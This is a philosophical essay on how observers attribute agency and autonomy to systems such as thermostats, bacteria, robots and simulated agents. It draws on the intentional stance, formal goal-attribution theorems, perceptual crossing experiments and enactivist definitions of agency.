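To avoid an arbitrary list of devices, an observer could include every device that a computer program can describe and give shorter programs more weight. Orseau and colleagues point out that such a program can contain a general planner and a goal, and so imitate any agent. The agent description's advantage over the device description is then limited by the length of the planner's code, however long the history of behaviour. Penalising slow programs as well would weaken this effect, but then too many things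 might look like agents, because the agent models are not penalised for their planning. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. Someone still has to decide how heavy that penalty should be, and Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is a subjective probability.

### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which goals a system's behaviour would be optimal for, without using weights. They study *as-if agency*, which means behaviour that fits what a rational agent would do, whatever else true agency may require. They acknowledge that some philosophers, including Jonas, deny that thermostats are agents, but reply that even a sceptic can want a theory of the sense in which a thermostat behaves like an agent.

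Their framework has three parts. A *policy* gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs, so it includes how the system would respond in situations that never arise. A *teleo-environment* is an imagined world that receives the system's outputs, returns its inputs, and produces a success signal that the system cannot sense. It represents what the observer takes the system to believe about the world and to want, and it need not resemble the system's real surroundings. A policy is *optimal* for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of achieving success at least once. If the system's policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, the observer may attribute the corresponding beliefs and goal to the system.

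On these terms every system has at least one interpretation. In what McGregor and colleagues call the "doom" environment, success is impossible whatever the policy, so every policy is optimal, including a stone's. A stricter test is whether some teleo-environment *specifies* a policy, meaning that the policy is the only optimal one. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that all deterministic policies, which involve no chance, can be specified in this way, and that no others can.

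A two-state thermostat shows how the proof works. It reads "cold" or "warm" at each step and then sets a heater to on or off. The first output comes before any reading, so in this example the heater starts off. After that, the thermostat sets the heater to on after every cold reading and off after every warm one.

One natural goal is for a visitor, who will call once at an unpredictable time, to find the room comfortable. The room starts out warm, and draughts and sunshine make each reading cold or warm at random. The room is comfortable whenever the heater's setting suits the latest reading. At each step until the visitor comes, there is a one in ten chance that she arrives. The thermostat always has the right setting, and she will come sooner or later, so it succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy has some chance of choosing the wrong setting after some run of readings, and the visitor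 could arrive at that moment. Its chance of success is therefore below 1, so the thermostat's policy is the only optimal one.

The thermostat's policy is also the only optimal one for a contrived goal that has nothing to do with comfort. The readings again arrive at random. The switch must be off at the start, on after every "cold" and off after every "warm". As long as it has followed this pattern, each step brings success with probability 3/4. After the first departure, success is impossible. The thermostat never departs from the pattern, so it succeeds with probability 1. A rival policy can depart before it succeeds, because the probability of *n* steps without success is (1/4)^*n*, which is never zero. Its probability of success is therefore below 1.

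McGregor and colleagues use this second construction for every deterministic policy. It works equally well for a thermostat whose switch has jammed in the off position, since one need only require that the switch stay off. One could also quite naturally describe this thermostat as believing that the room is always too warm.

A thermostat that tosses a coin after each cold reading follows a mixture of other policies, so its chance of success is a weighted average of theirs. An average cannot be higher than all of the numbers that go into it, so at least one of those other policies does as well or better. The coin-tossing policy may still be optimal for some goals, but it is never the only optimal policy.

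An observer can also keep updating one attribution over time without contradicting herself, though many others remain open to her at every step. McGregor and colleagues prove that if she may attribute some beliefs and a goal to a system now, then after the next reading she may attribute an updated version of them. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added assumption that the system has not yet succeeded. The thermostat, for example, cannot sense whether the visitor has already come. If the visitor has, the thermostat's settings no longer matter, so it does best to behave as though she were still on her way.

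### What behaviour leaves open

These theorems are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by a special feature of their behaviour. McGregor and colleagues give their theorist the whole policy, which is more than anyone could learn by watching. Even then, a goal can specify any behaviour without randomness, and no others. The jammed thermostat therefore qualifies, but the bacterium in the enactivists' stock example does not, because it tumbles at random.

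The result for the bacterium depends on comparing its behaviour with every possible policy. McGregor and colleagues describe a driver who wants to take the second of many identical exits but cannot remember whether she has already passed one. If she turns off at each exit with probability *p*, her chance of success is (1 − *p*)*p*, which reaches its maximum of one in four when *p* is one half. Tossing a coin is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver without memory. A bacterium's tumbling might likewise be the best that such a simple creature can do. But to say so, the observer has to know what else the bacterium could have done, which requires knowing something about how it works.

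McGregor and colleagues say that their results call into question Orseau and colleagues' proposed way of telling agents from non-agents. The results do show that behaviour alone cannot decide the matter. They are a weaker objection to the calculation itself, which also uses the weights an observer gives to possible goals. If the observer gives a contrived goal very little weight, that goal will have little effect on the result. The theorems show how much the result depends on these weights.

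McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank attributions, and that it has no counterpart to Dennett's point that the intentional stance is far more useful for some systems than for others. They doubt that anyone would gain much by explaining a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that it must do exactly what it does, and they suspect that limits on memory and computation will help to rule out such beliefs. They also cannot distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

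Dennett likens beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful in physics. He contrasts these with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. The comparison suggests that contrived goals are also well defined but useless, though a criterion would be better than an analogy.

In *Really Real Patterns*, Millhouse (2021) asks how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. He argues that if the system really has the pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation. For a chess computer, this test would probably favour the goal of winning over a contrived goal that lists the right move in every position. It is less helpful for a thermostat, whose complete list of responses fits on two lines. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife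 edge" for a similar reason, since "start heating when it is cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, instead asks whether talk of wants unifies behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different cues, and he thinks it unlikely that any single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and no others. In all of them, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. By this standard, talk of wants adds nothing to the explanation of a thermostat, because a single mechanism already accounts for every switching. The same is largely true of the simplified bacterium, since one link between the sugar gradient and the rate of tumbling explains all its movements. Enactivists would need a reason other than the variety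 of its behaviour to treat the bacterium differently from the thermostat.

### Where enactivists part company with Dennett

Dennett ascribes beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour they help to predict, whereas enactivists ascribe autonomy only to closed networks and find it in the cell's organisation. A system can meet either standard without meeting the other. Thermostats and cash machines fail the test for closure, however well the intentional stance predicts their behaviour. A chemist's vesicle can pass that test while doing almost nothing that an observer would need to ascribe beliefs or desires to predict.

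Dennett and the enactivists also require different evidence. Dennett's observer is justified if her predictions come true, even if she doesn't know why they do. He illustrates this with an imaginary group of people whose lives astrology predicts correctly. Astrologers could use their method on these people without knowing why it worked, and finding out would be a separate inquiry. An enactivist needs to know why the predictions succeed before she can call something autonomous. Rohde and Stewart therefore answer Dennett by asking for knowledge of the mechanism behind the behaviour, and some researchers on artificial agents look for goals by intervening on causal models.

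The sharpest disagreement is over whose standards a system can fail to meet. In McGregor and colleagues' framework, a thermostat that jams becomes optimal for a different goal, and it fails only by the standards of someone who wants a warm room. This is close to Maturana's view of error. Dennett leaves more room for the idea of error, because he asks which desires a system *ought* to have and treats a false belief as something that needs a special explanation. He puts survival near the top of the desires he attributes to living things, as an enactivist would, but his reason is that assuming it leads to good predictions.

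Enactivists who follow Jonas think this gets the order wrong. Suppose a bacterium swims into a poison that triggers its sugar receptors. An observer can always construct a teleo-environment in which swimming into the poison was the right thing to do, and the bacterium's movements alone cannot rule it out. Enactivists reply that the membrane and metabolism that kept the cell in existence are now breaking down. If that is enough to make the swim a mistake, the standard it failed to meet did not come from the observer. The thermostat has no comparable standard, since a cold room does it no harm and the householder chose the temperature it failed to reach.

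## Strengthening the judgement with a generative mechanism

The engineer and the zoologist who disagreed about the light-seeking robot could learn more by taking off its cover. Suppose they find that the left light sensor drives the right wheel, the right sensor drives the left wheel, and nothing else connects the sensors to the wheels. More light on one side makes the opposite wheel spin faster, which turns the robot towards the lamp. They can test this account by taping over the left sensor. The right wheel should stop, and the robot should circle to the right. If it does, the zoologist has good reason to give up the idea that the robot plans its route.

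A behaviour's *generative mechanism* is the organisation or process that produces it. In *Ascriptional and ‘genuine’ autonomy*, Rohde and Stewart argue that by studying this mechanism, a scientist can get beyond her first impression that something is autonomous, even though she remains an observer.

### From ascription to fortified ascription

Rohde and Stewart start from the ordinary distinction between judging that a system is autonomous and its actually being autonomous, since people make mistakes. They call the judgement an *ascription* and contrast it with the "genuine" fact. On the ordinary view, an ascription is correct if it matches the fact.

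For a constructivist, a biologist who reports that a cell is genuinely autonomous is only making another judgement. Rohde and Stewart hold that no observer can take up another organism's perspective, so she cannot check her judgement from the cell's point of view. They conclude that a strict distinction between ascription and fact cannot hold.

They keep it anyway because it has often helped to clear up confusion, and they look for what makes it useful. They find a difference between judgements based on appearances alone and judgements also based on a serious hypothesis about the mechanism that generates those appearances. They call the second kind a *fortified ascription*. Scientists can and do compare judgements made with and without knowledge of a mechanism, whereas nobody can compare a judgement with an unobserved fact.

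A realist could accept nearly all of this. She would say that evidence about mechanisms brings a judgement closer to the truth, and a constructivist would say it makes the judgement better supported, but both would run the same experiments. They would disagree only about whether a further fact about autonomy could remain unknown after all the evidence was in.

Rohde and Stewart contrast their proposal with two familiar ways of judging by appearances. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which a computer tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. The judge sees only the replies and is not allowed to find out what produces them. Dennett's intentional stance also disregards a system's internal workings. An observer who follows Rohde and Stewart can start in either way, but she must then ask what produces the replies or the behaviour, and she may have to withdraw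 her ascription when she finds out.

Dennett allows us to examine a system's internal workings. He disagrees with Rohde and Stewart about how to judge two systems that behave alike but work differently. If the intentional stance predicts both equally well, Dennett has no reason to call only one of them a believer, but Rohde and Stewart can say that the ascription has better support in one case than in the other.

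Observers who look inside the robot still choose how to describe it. The engineer and the zoologist described it in terms of sensors and wheels and ignored the colour of its paint and the chemistry of its battery. Another pair of observers might have divided it up differently. But once the engineer and the zoologist had chosen their terms, they could not decide what the robot did when they taped over a sensor.

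### An experiment in recognising another person

Rohde and Stewart illustrate their proposal with an experiment from the University of Compiègne in France, in which people had to recognise another person from almost no sensory information. Rohde and Stewart treat the ability to recognise "intentionality" in something as closely connected with ascribing autonomy to it. Auvray, Lenay and Stewart published the results in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (2009), and Lenay and Stewart analysed them further in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (2012).

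The idea came from work with infants. Sangati and Fukushima (2023) recount in *PCE simulation toolkit* that infants in an earlier study watched their mothers either over a live video link or in a recording of a previous exchange, and that the recording distressed them. The mother's face and movements were similar in both cases, but only the live mother responded to the child. The Compiègne group wanted to know whether adults could detect this responsiveness without any other cues.

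Two blindfolded people sit in separate rooms. Each has one hand on a mouse and a finger of the other hand on a set of small pins. The mouse moves a sensor, 4 pixels wide, along a line of 600 pixels whose ends join to form a circle. Whenever the sensor meets something, the pins press against the finger. They press in the same way whatever the sensor has met, and each participant can meet three things:

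- the other person's sensor, in which case both people feel the pins;
- a fixed object, 4 pixels wide, which the other person cannot feel;
- a moving lure, also 4 pixels wide, which stays exactly 50 pixels to the right of the other person's sensor as if a rigid rod joined them.

The lure copies every movement the other person makes, so nobody can tell the two apart by how they move. The only difference is that Ben feels it when Ann touches his sensor, but not when she touches his lure.

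*Joint Perception of a Shared Object* describes an experiment in which ten pairs took part in three five-minute sessions. The experimenters told participants that they would meet a fixed object, a moving object and their partner, but did not explain how the moving object was related to the partner. Participants had to click the mouse whenever they judged they had met their partner. In 62% of clicks, the two sensors were within 30 pixels of each other, a range that covers only about a tenth of the circle.

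Lenay and Stewart then traced each click to what the participant had touched in the preceding two seconds. They compared how many clicks they traced to each thing with how often participants touched it.

| What the participant touched | Share of contacts | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's sensor | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Moving lure | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

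The last column would be 1 for an object that received clicks in proportion to contacts. Participants were about four times as likely to click after touching something that moved as after touching the fixed object, so they could clearly tell these apart. But they were no more likely to click after touching their partner than after touching the lure. The ratio for the lure is slightly higher, but the results varied so much between participants that this probably means nothing.

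The frequency of contact alone therefore explains the participants' success in telling the partner from the lure. The partner accounted for 78% of their contacts with moving things and 74% of their clicks in response to moving things. They would have done about as well by clicking at random whenever they touched something that moved.

### Why partners stay together

People exploring with such a device tend to reverse direction when the pins press, so they pass back and forth over whatever they have found. This habit has different results for the three objects.

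If Ann finds the fixed object, she keeps crossing it at the same place, learns that it does not move, and goes elsewhere. If she finds Ben, both feel the contact and turn back, so they keep meeting. If she finds Ben's lure, she turns back, but Ben feels nothing and continues on his way, taking the lure with him. *Multi-Scale Coordination of Distinctive Movement Patterns During Embodied Interaction* calls this last case one-directional coupling and reserves "mutual encounter" for contact that both people feel.

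The back-and-forth between Ann and Ben is an *attractor*, a pattern of movement that a system tends to fall into and then stay in. The two can drift along the line together while they keep crossing, so the attractor has no fixed place on the line. Lenay and Stewart found that participants tended to click after making several contacts within two seconds with something whose position they couldn't determine. Ben fits this description as long as he and Ann keep turning back towards each other, but his lure usually doesn't because it soon leaves.

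The account also predicts when Ann will be wrong. Suppose Ben has found his own fixed object and is moving back and forth over it, 50 pixels to the left of Ann. His lure then moves back and forth over Ann. She gets repeated contacts with something that keeps moving, so she clicks. Lenay and Stewart write that "the individuals fail whereas the collective action succeeds".

In this sense, the mechanism lies in the pair. Both people contribute, since each has to turn back after a contact and apply some rule about when to click. But nothing about Ann alone explains why she spends more time with Ben than with his lure, because she behaves the same way towards both. The difference comes from how Ben responds when she touches him. A psychologist who studied Ann by herself, with a recording of somebody else's movements, could learn all her habits and still not find out why she succeeds.

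Auvray and Rohde (2012), in *Perceptual crossing*, use the experiment to argue that psychologists miss something when they study social understanding only in people who watch others without interacting with them. Lenay and Stewart make the same criticism of most research on the intentional stance, which separates the person who judges from the scene she judges. In their experiment, Ann has to recognise someone who is also trying to recognise her.

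For Rohde and Stewart's purposes, the experiment has two kinds of observer. Ann makes a quick ascription from a few taps on her finger. The experimenter, who can see all the movements, knows why ascriptions like Ann's are usually right and when they go wrong. That knowledge strengthens the ascription.

The example is also easier than the cases that concern enactivists. The experimenters built the shared space and know which object is Ben, so they can score every click as correct or incorrect, but nobody can score judgements about bacteria this way. The experimenters also know in advance that Ben is a person, whereas the dispute about simple organisms is over whether there is an agent at all. So the experiment shows that a mechanism can explain why an ascription is reliable, but it cannot show what would make an ascription of autonomy correct.

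### Giving each object its own sound

In the first experiment the three objects felt identical, which hardly ever happens outside a laboratory. Lenay and Stewart therefore ran a second one with 20 new participants, in which each object made its own sound: a car horn, a lorry horn or a bicycle bell. Participants had to work out which sound belonged to their partner, which to the moving object and which to the fixed one. Each person did four two-minute sessions, and the experimenters switched which object made which sound every time.

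Participants matched all three sounds correctly in 60 of 80 sessions and identified the fixed object 94% of the time. Someone who recognised the fixed object and guessed the rest would identify the partner correctly half the time, but 85% of participants did so in the last session. When Ann can label what she has met, she can notice that one of the moving things keeps coming back to her and the other doesn't. She then has an individual ability that she lacked in the first experiment, and she acquired it by taking part in the joint pattern.

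It made no significant difference whether the moving object copied the partner's movements live, as in the first two sessions, or replayed his movements from an earlier session, as in the last two. The account predicts this, because the object does not respond to Ann in either case. However, participants were also improving with practice, which confounds the comparison.

The results give almost no evidence that one person's success in naming the sounds depended on their partner's. In 46 of the 60 perfect sessions, the partner's session was also perfect. Lenay and Stewart put the number expected by chance at 35, which would suggest that partners tended to succeed together. But three quarters of all sessions were perfect, so even if partners' results were unrelated, the partner's session should also have been perfect in about 45 of the 60.

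Other researchers have since changed the equipment but kept the task. *A Sensorimotor Signature of the Transition to Conscious Social Perception* describes a version in which participants use a trackball and a small motor that vibrates in the hand. Each trial lasts 60 seconds, and the computer records both positions a hundred times a second. Researchers can use these records to test a claim about mechanisms by checking whether partners turn back when the account predicts they will.

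### Simulated pairs

Researchers cannot rewire Ann to see which of her habits matter, but they can build simple simulated agents and rewire those. Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka made an early model of the experiment for this purpose. They used it to predict how people would move, how delays would affect them and how well the interaction would withstand disturbances, which experimenters could then test with people.

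Most of these models rely on artificial evolution. The researcher starts with a population of small neural networks whose connections have random strengths, tests them on the task by computer, copies the more successful ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The simulated agents do not click, and their score depends on how close together they stay. The models can therefore explain how two systems remain in contact, but not how a person comes to judge that somebody is there.

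Sangati and Fukushima point out that nearly all the earlier models paired each agent with an exact copy of itself, whereas human partners are different people and may use different strategies. To see whether this mattered, they evolved some agents with copies of themselves and others with different partners, using networks of one to four neurons. The agents moved round a ring 300 units long for 2,000 steps, from 30 different starting arrangements, and their score was the worst of the 30 results.

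When they paired agents with copies of themselves, they did 40 runs with each size of network. No run with one or two neurons produced a solution that still worked from new starting positions. Two runs with three neurons did, as did three runs with four neurons. When the two agents evolved separately, all ten runs at every size succeeded, including those with one neuron per agent.

The separately evolved agents succeeded by doing different things. In a typical pair, both travelled in the same direction round the ring, one slowly and the other fast. The slow one sped up when it touched something, and the fast one slowed down. After they met, their speeds were almost equal, and one kept catching up with the other. Speeding up on contact helps an agent stay with its partner only if the partner slows down, so neither agent's rule explains the result without the other's.

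Even two identical networks can come to behave differently. In one successful run with four neurons, the two copies had similar internal activity until about step 400. They then crossed and began to travel in the same direction, and from that point their internal states diverged. Someone who knew the wiring but not the history of contacts between them could not have predicted what either would do next.

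These results support the idea that a mechanism can lie in a pair, but they don't show that human pairs use any of these mechanisms. The separately evolved agents had 2,000 generations to adjust to each other, whereas Ann and Ben may never have met. The simulations also produced several solutions to the same task, and people might use one of them, a mixture or something else.

The history of these models shows how easily an assumption can be mistaken for a finding. According to Sangati and Fukushima, Rohde and Di Paolo introduced an artificial delay between contact and sensation, and later modellers kept it because it seemed to help agents cross back and forth as people do. Izquierdo and colleagues then obtained the same behaviour without a delay, and experiments with human participants suggested that delays don't help people coordinate. The earlier models were hard to reproduce because nobody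 had published their code, so Sangati and Fukushima released the code for their own.

### Models of autonomy and autonomous models

Rohde and Stewart conclude from such work that computer models are valuable to the study of artificial autonomy because they let a scientist examine a proposed generative mechanism in detail. Fortified ascriptions need this kind of knowledge. Their example from evolutionary theory is the *Baldwin effect*, the idea that what animals learn during their lives can influence how their species evolves, even though they do not pass on what they have learned. Some biologists suspected that it relied on the discredited theory that offspring inherit acquired traits.

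Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan answered this suspicion with a simulation in 1987. Each simulated organism had 20 connections, and only one combination of settings was useful. Genes fixed some of the connections, and the organism could try out different settings for the rest. Organisms born with more of the right settings tended to find the useful combination sooner and so had more offspring. Over many generations, genes came to fix much of what earlier organisms had to learn, even though no organism passed on what it had learned.

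Rohde and Stewart say that this model put the Baldwin effect beyond doubt. It established that the effect is possible without the inheritance of acquired traits, but biologists can find out how often the effect has shaped real species only by studying those species. A model of autonomy has the same value and limit. It can show that a particular organisation is enough to produce a particular behaviour, and so turn a vague suggestion into a serious hypothesis.

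As with the simulated vesicle, a model can help to explain autonomy without being autonomous itself. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, argue that if a designer has fully specified a system's identity and the system cannot renew its own constitution by its own actions, it can only follow the laws in its design, however lifelike or adaptable its behaviour. This applies to the simulated agents on their ring. They stay together for hundreds of steps, and a spectator might well say that they enjoy each other's company, but their networks never rebuild themselves.

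"Fortified" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because knowing the mechanism can just as well weaken an ascription, and the word fits only ascriptions that survive that knowledge. A spectator who learns that each agent consists of one neuron and two motors, for example, has good reason to stop talking about company.

An observer can apply the criterion in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind* without knowing where a system came from. She can find out whether the system renews its own parts by watching what happens when parts fail. This matters because, as Cummins observes, a machine carries no visible mark to show whether somebody designed it or it evolved, so one has to know its history to tell.

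### Cummins's objection

Cummins doubts that generative mechanisms can do what Rohde and Stewart want. He says that one can write machine-executable procedures for many kinds of process, but that running a procedure does not show that it corresponds to anything in the world.

He compares their strategy with one from the psychology of reasoning. In 1983 the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird required a theory of the mind to take the form of an "effective procedure", one that a simple machine could follow. Such a machine cannot use intuition or magic, so the theory cannot depend on them without anyone noticing. Cummins replies that this makes a theory look objective without giving any evidence that it is true. He thinks the same appeal has given artificial intelligence and parts of cognitive psychology unearned authority, and that talk of generative mechanisms may "convince friends, but will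 hardly convert sceptics".

He is right about procedures. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly, but nobody would take that as evidence about how a child multiplies. The artificial delay in the enactivists' own perceptual crossing models is a good example. Agents with the delay behaved rather like people, but researchers learned very little from this about whether people need one.

But a hypothesis about a mechanism can also predict what will happen when somebody interferes with the mechanism, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. A teacher who suspects that a child forgets to carry digits can set problems with and without carrying and see which ones the child gets wrong. The calculator's procedure predicts no mistakes, so it doesn't explain how that child adds.

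Experimenters could run tests of this kind on the explanation of perceptual crossing. Suppose they changed the device so that Ben also felt the pins whenever Ann touched his lure. He would then turn back, the lure would turn back with him, and Ann should stay in contact with the lure about as easily as with Ben. If they instead disconnected Ben's pins, Ann should lose him as quickly as she now loses his lure. A psychologist who thought Ann recognised some humanlike quality in Ben's movements would have no reason to expect either result, as long as his way of moving stayed the same.

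The published figures already count against one rival explanation, that participants could tell from the pattern of taps whether they had met a partner or a lure. If they could, they should have clicked more readily after contact with the partner, but they did not. Sceptics of enactivism can check this as easily as supporters can, whether or not they accept the term "interaction".

This reply works only where researchers carry out the tests. Rohde and Stewart ask for a serious hypothesis and scientific study of the mechanism, so their proposal requires more than a model that runs. But they come close to the mistake Cummins describes when they say that a simulation put the Baldwin effect beyond doubt.

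Cummins raises a second difficulty, which tests of this kind don't remove. Even a correct description of a mechanism may not be enough to determine whether the system is an agent. He notes that an engineer could have designed the simplified bacterium's exact mechanism, and says that nothing in it warrants talk of agency. Scientists call the cell an agent because they also understand that swimming towards sugar helps it continue to exist, and he thinks that in saying so they briefly adopt the bacterium's perspective.

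His description covers only the mechanism that produces the swimming. The cell also has a metabolism, which uses the sugar and keeps the sensor and the motor in working order. The description leaves out that the swimming supports this metabolism. A biologist can test whether it does by disabling the receptors of some cells in a dish where sugar is scarce and seeing whether they die sooner than the rest. A robot built to the same plan, with a battery that somebody else charges, would fail the corresponding test. So an observer who wants to know whether something is an agent has to study more than the mechanism behind the behaviour that first caught her attention.

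She also needs to know what counts as an agent. The engineer and the zoologist could agree about every wire in the robot and every reaction in the bacterium and still disagree about whether either is an agent, if they mean different things by "agent". Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde tried to remove such disagreements by defining agency in terms of what generates it.

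## Three conditions for an agent that marks itself off

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde review earlier definitions of agency and find that most of them rely on words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. In their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count anything as an agent if it "can be viewed as" perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. This definition leaves the observer to decide what is an agent, and a thermostat would easily qualify.

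Barandiaran and colleagues start by describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment, a description they expect few people to dispute. They draw three conditions from it. The system must define itself as an individual (*individuality*), it must be the active source of its interaction with the environment (*interactional asymmetry*), and it must regulate that interaction according to norms of its own (*normativity*). They hold that an agent needs all three and nothing more, because they find it very difficult to imagine a system that meets these conditions and isn't an agent.

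An observer could still apply this checklist by looking only at how a system appears. "Defining Agency" therefore calls for a *generative* definition, one that describes an organisation capable of producing all three features, and cites Rohde and Stewart on the weakness of ascriptions based only on behaviour.

### Who draws the observer's boundary?

A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace, but only because somebody works there. Barandiaran and colleagues use this example to show that an observer can draw a line around almost anything. They want to know what makes one line better than another, and part of their answer is an argument by regress. It develops a remark by Jonas, who said that people lend an artefact its identity, whereas a living thing owns its identity. The argument has five premises:

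1. Every agent is an individual, so something must distinguish it from its surroundings.
2. Either the agent distinguishes itself or an observer distinguishes it.
3. Every observer is an agent.
4. An observer must already be an individual before she can distinguish anything else.
5. A chain of observers, each of whom owes her individuality to the next, explains nothing if it never ends.

So at least one agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that a system must define its own identity to be an agent.

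Premise 2 leaves out the possibility that physical forces alone might make something an individual. The forces between a pebble's molecules hold it together without an observer's help and without the pebble doing anything to maintain itself. Barandiaran and colleagues discuss such forces and reply that it remains unclear what belongs to a planetary system, or to a clock "as a clock", until an observer adds a criterion. This is plausible for planetary systems, which have no obvious outer edge, but less so for an atomic nucleus or a robot whose parts someone has bolted together. If physical cohesion is enough to make something an individual, the chain of observers need never start. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that agents have a different kind of individuality, but they would need a separate argument for that.

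Premise 4 is true, but it leads to a chain of observers only if an observer's attention is what makes something an individual. A biologist who picks out a cell under a microscope has to exist as an individual, but nobody has to be picking her out. So the argument works against the claim that there is no fact about agents without an observer, but not against the weaker claim that observers select which systems to study.

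Maturana would dispute premise 5, since he thinks observers can distinguish one another in a circle. But a circle seems no better than an endless chain here. Under premise 4, making an individual is more like giving birth to someone than vouching for them, and two people cannot give birth to each other.

Even if all five premises are true, they do not support the stronger conclusion. Suppose Ann keeps herself alive and draws the boundary between a robotic vacuum cleaner and its surroundings. The robot's boundary depends on Ann, whose own boundary depends on her metabolism, and the chain ends there. The argument does not rule out that the robot is an agent whose boundary was drawn by someone else.

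To exclude the robot, Barandiaran and colleagues need a further premise, that a boundary supplied by an observer is not enough for agency. One argument for this is that an agent does something *by itself*, and if Ann could just as well have drawn her line around the robot and its charging station, then her choice determines what "itself" refers to. Stapleton and Froese (2016), in *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment*, point out that a researcher can treat one laboratory robot as the system, or a swarm of them, or a robot together with its surroundings. They see no basis for calling any of these choices more correct than the others. They contrast this with a cell, which an observer can see is distinguishing itself once the observer has distinguished it "appropriately". The test for closure can define "appropriately" without presupposing that the cell distinguishes itself. But the argument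 is about what "by itself" means, so someone who uses "agent" as Dennett would can reject it without falling into a regress.

### The gliding bird and the diver

An individual constantly exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, but only some of these exchanges are things it does. One way to identify these is by the source of their energy. A cell uses energy it has gathered itself to pump ions out through its membrane, but it doesn't supply the energy when water floods in and bursts it. Stuart Kauffman, and also Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, have explained agency along these lines.

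Barandiaran and colleagues reply with the example of a gliding bird. The wind supplies most of the energy and the bird steers with very small movements, yet the bird is surely doing something. We can say that a slight wing movement caused the bird to fly towards its target, but only if "cause" does not mean "supply the energy". Barandiaran (2025) gives a more extreme example in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule and may send millions of people to another country, whereas moving them there by external force would take at least a billion joules.

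Another way to identify the source of an interaction is to measure influence statistically. If changes in the bird's muscles regularly precede changes in its path, and the reverse is less common, then the bird is the source. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that such measures often assume that the statistics stay the same over time and that the interaction is only weakly non-linear, and many real interactions violate these assumptions. They compare someone who dives into the sea with someone who falls off a cliff. The dive is an action and the fall isn't, but gravity and air resistance dominate both descents except for a fraction of a second at the edge. A statistical measure would probably miss the difference unless a researcher had a large sample of nearly identical falls.

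This second example is weaker than the bird example because a statistician could ignore the descent and examine only the moment at the edge, where the difference lies. But the statistician would need a reason to choose that moment, and the obvious reason is that the diver changes what can happen to her next.

### Changing the conditions of an interaction

Barandiaran and colleagues build their own account on this idea. They say that an agent *modulates* its coupling with the environment, which means that it changes some of the conditions under which the two affect each other. They express this in three equations:

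dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of the environment. In the first equation, the function F gives dS/dt, the rate at which the agent's state changes, from the present states of both. In the second, G does the same for the environment. These two equations are symmetrical, since the agent and the environment each affect the other. Q stands for all the conditions and constraints on their interaction, including those inside the agent. In the third equation, p is the part of these conditions that the agent can change at a given time, and H gives the change in p, written Δp, from the agent's state alone. The subscript T means that this equation holds only during a certain interval, because an agent does not modulate its coupling with the environment all the time.

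Suppose a bird is gliding in air that rises at 2 metres a second. With its wings spread it sinks through the air at 1 metre a second, and with its wings half folded it sinks at 5. It therefore climbs at 1 metre a second with its wings spread and drops at 3 with them half folded. S includes the bird's height and the tension in its muscles, and E includes the movement of the air. Gravity and the shape of the wings both belong to Q, but only the shape of the wings belongs to p. The air still supplies most of the energy, but when the bird folds its wings, it changes a number in the first two equations, which then continue to hold with the new number.

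The diver changes her situation more drastically. While she stands on the cliff, the ground holds her up. A few muscle movements remove that condition and put her in free fall. The same movements on a beach would produce a small hop, so what an agent achieves by changing p also depends on the rest of Q.

The environment can influence p even though E does not appear on the right-hand side of the third equation, but the influence must pass through the agent's own state. A gust might startle the bird into folding its wings, for example. If the gust breaks a wing instead, the air has changed p directly and the bird has not acted. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for such accidents and reserve agency for systems that modulate their coupling systematically and repeatedly.

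Barandiaran and colleagues also admit that whether something counts as a condition or a variable is often the modeller's choice. She could treat the shape of the wings as part of S, governed by F like everything else about the bird, which would remove the third equation and leave two symmetrical ones. They answer that some constraints are *non-holonomic*, meaning they don't reduce to a fixed relation between positions. A car's wheels, for example, prevent it from sliding sideways at any moment, but it can still reach the next parking space by another route. However, a modeller could treat the angle of the front wheels as a variable, so the answer doesn't remove her choice.

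An experiment would be a better basis for the asymmetry. If a biologist temporarily blocked the nerves to the bird's wing muscles and the wings still folded in a gust, the air would be folding them. If they stopped folding, the wind's influence must normally pass through the bird. The result wouldn't depend on how she wrote her equations. A thermostat would also pass this test, because room temperature changes the boiler's setting only through the thermostat. So would a man who walks off a cliff because he isn't looking, since his own leg muscles took him over the edge. Interactional asymmetry therefore excludes less than its name suggests, and the condition about norms has to distinguish the diver from the careless walker, just as it has to exclude the tremors of Parkinson's disease.

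### Norms from the need to keep going

An agent can fail at what it is doing, unlike a planet, which cannot fail to obey the law of gravitation. Barandiaran and colleagues insist that the standard for this failure must come from the agent's own organisation, not from an observer's purposes. Varela (1997) had already written that an organism's identity is the reference point for its interactions and their significance.

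A schematic protocell, a simple precursor of living cells, shows how this could work. Barandiaran describes it with three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

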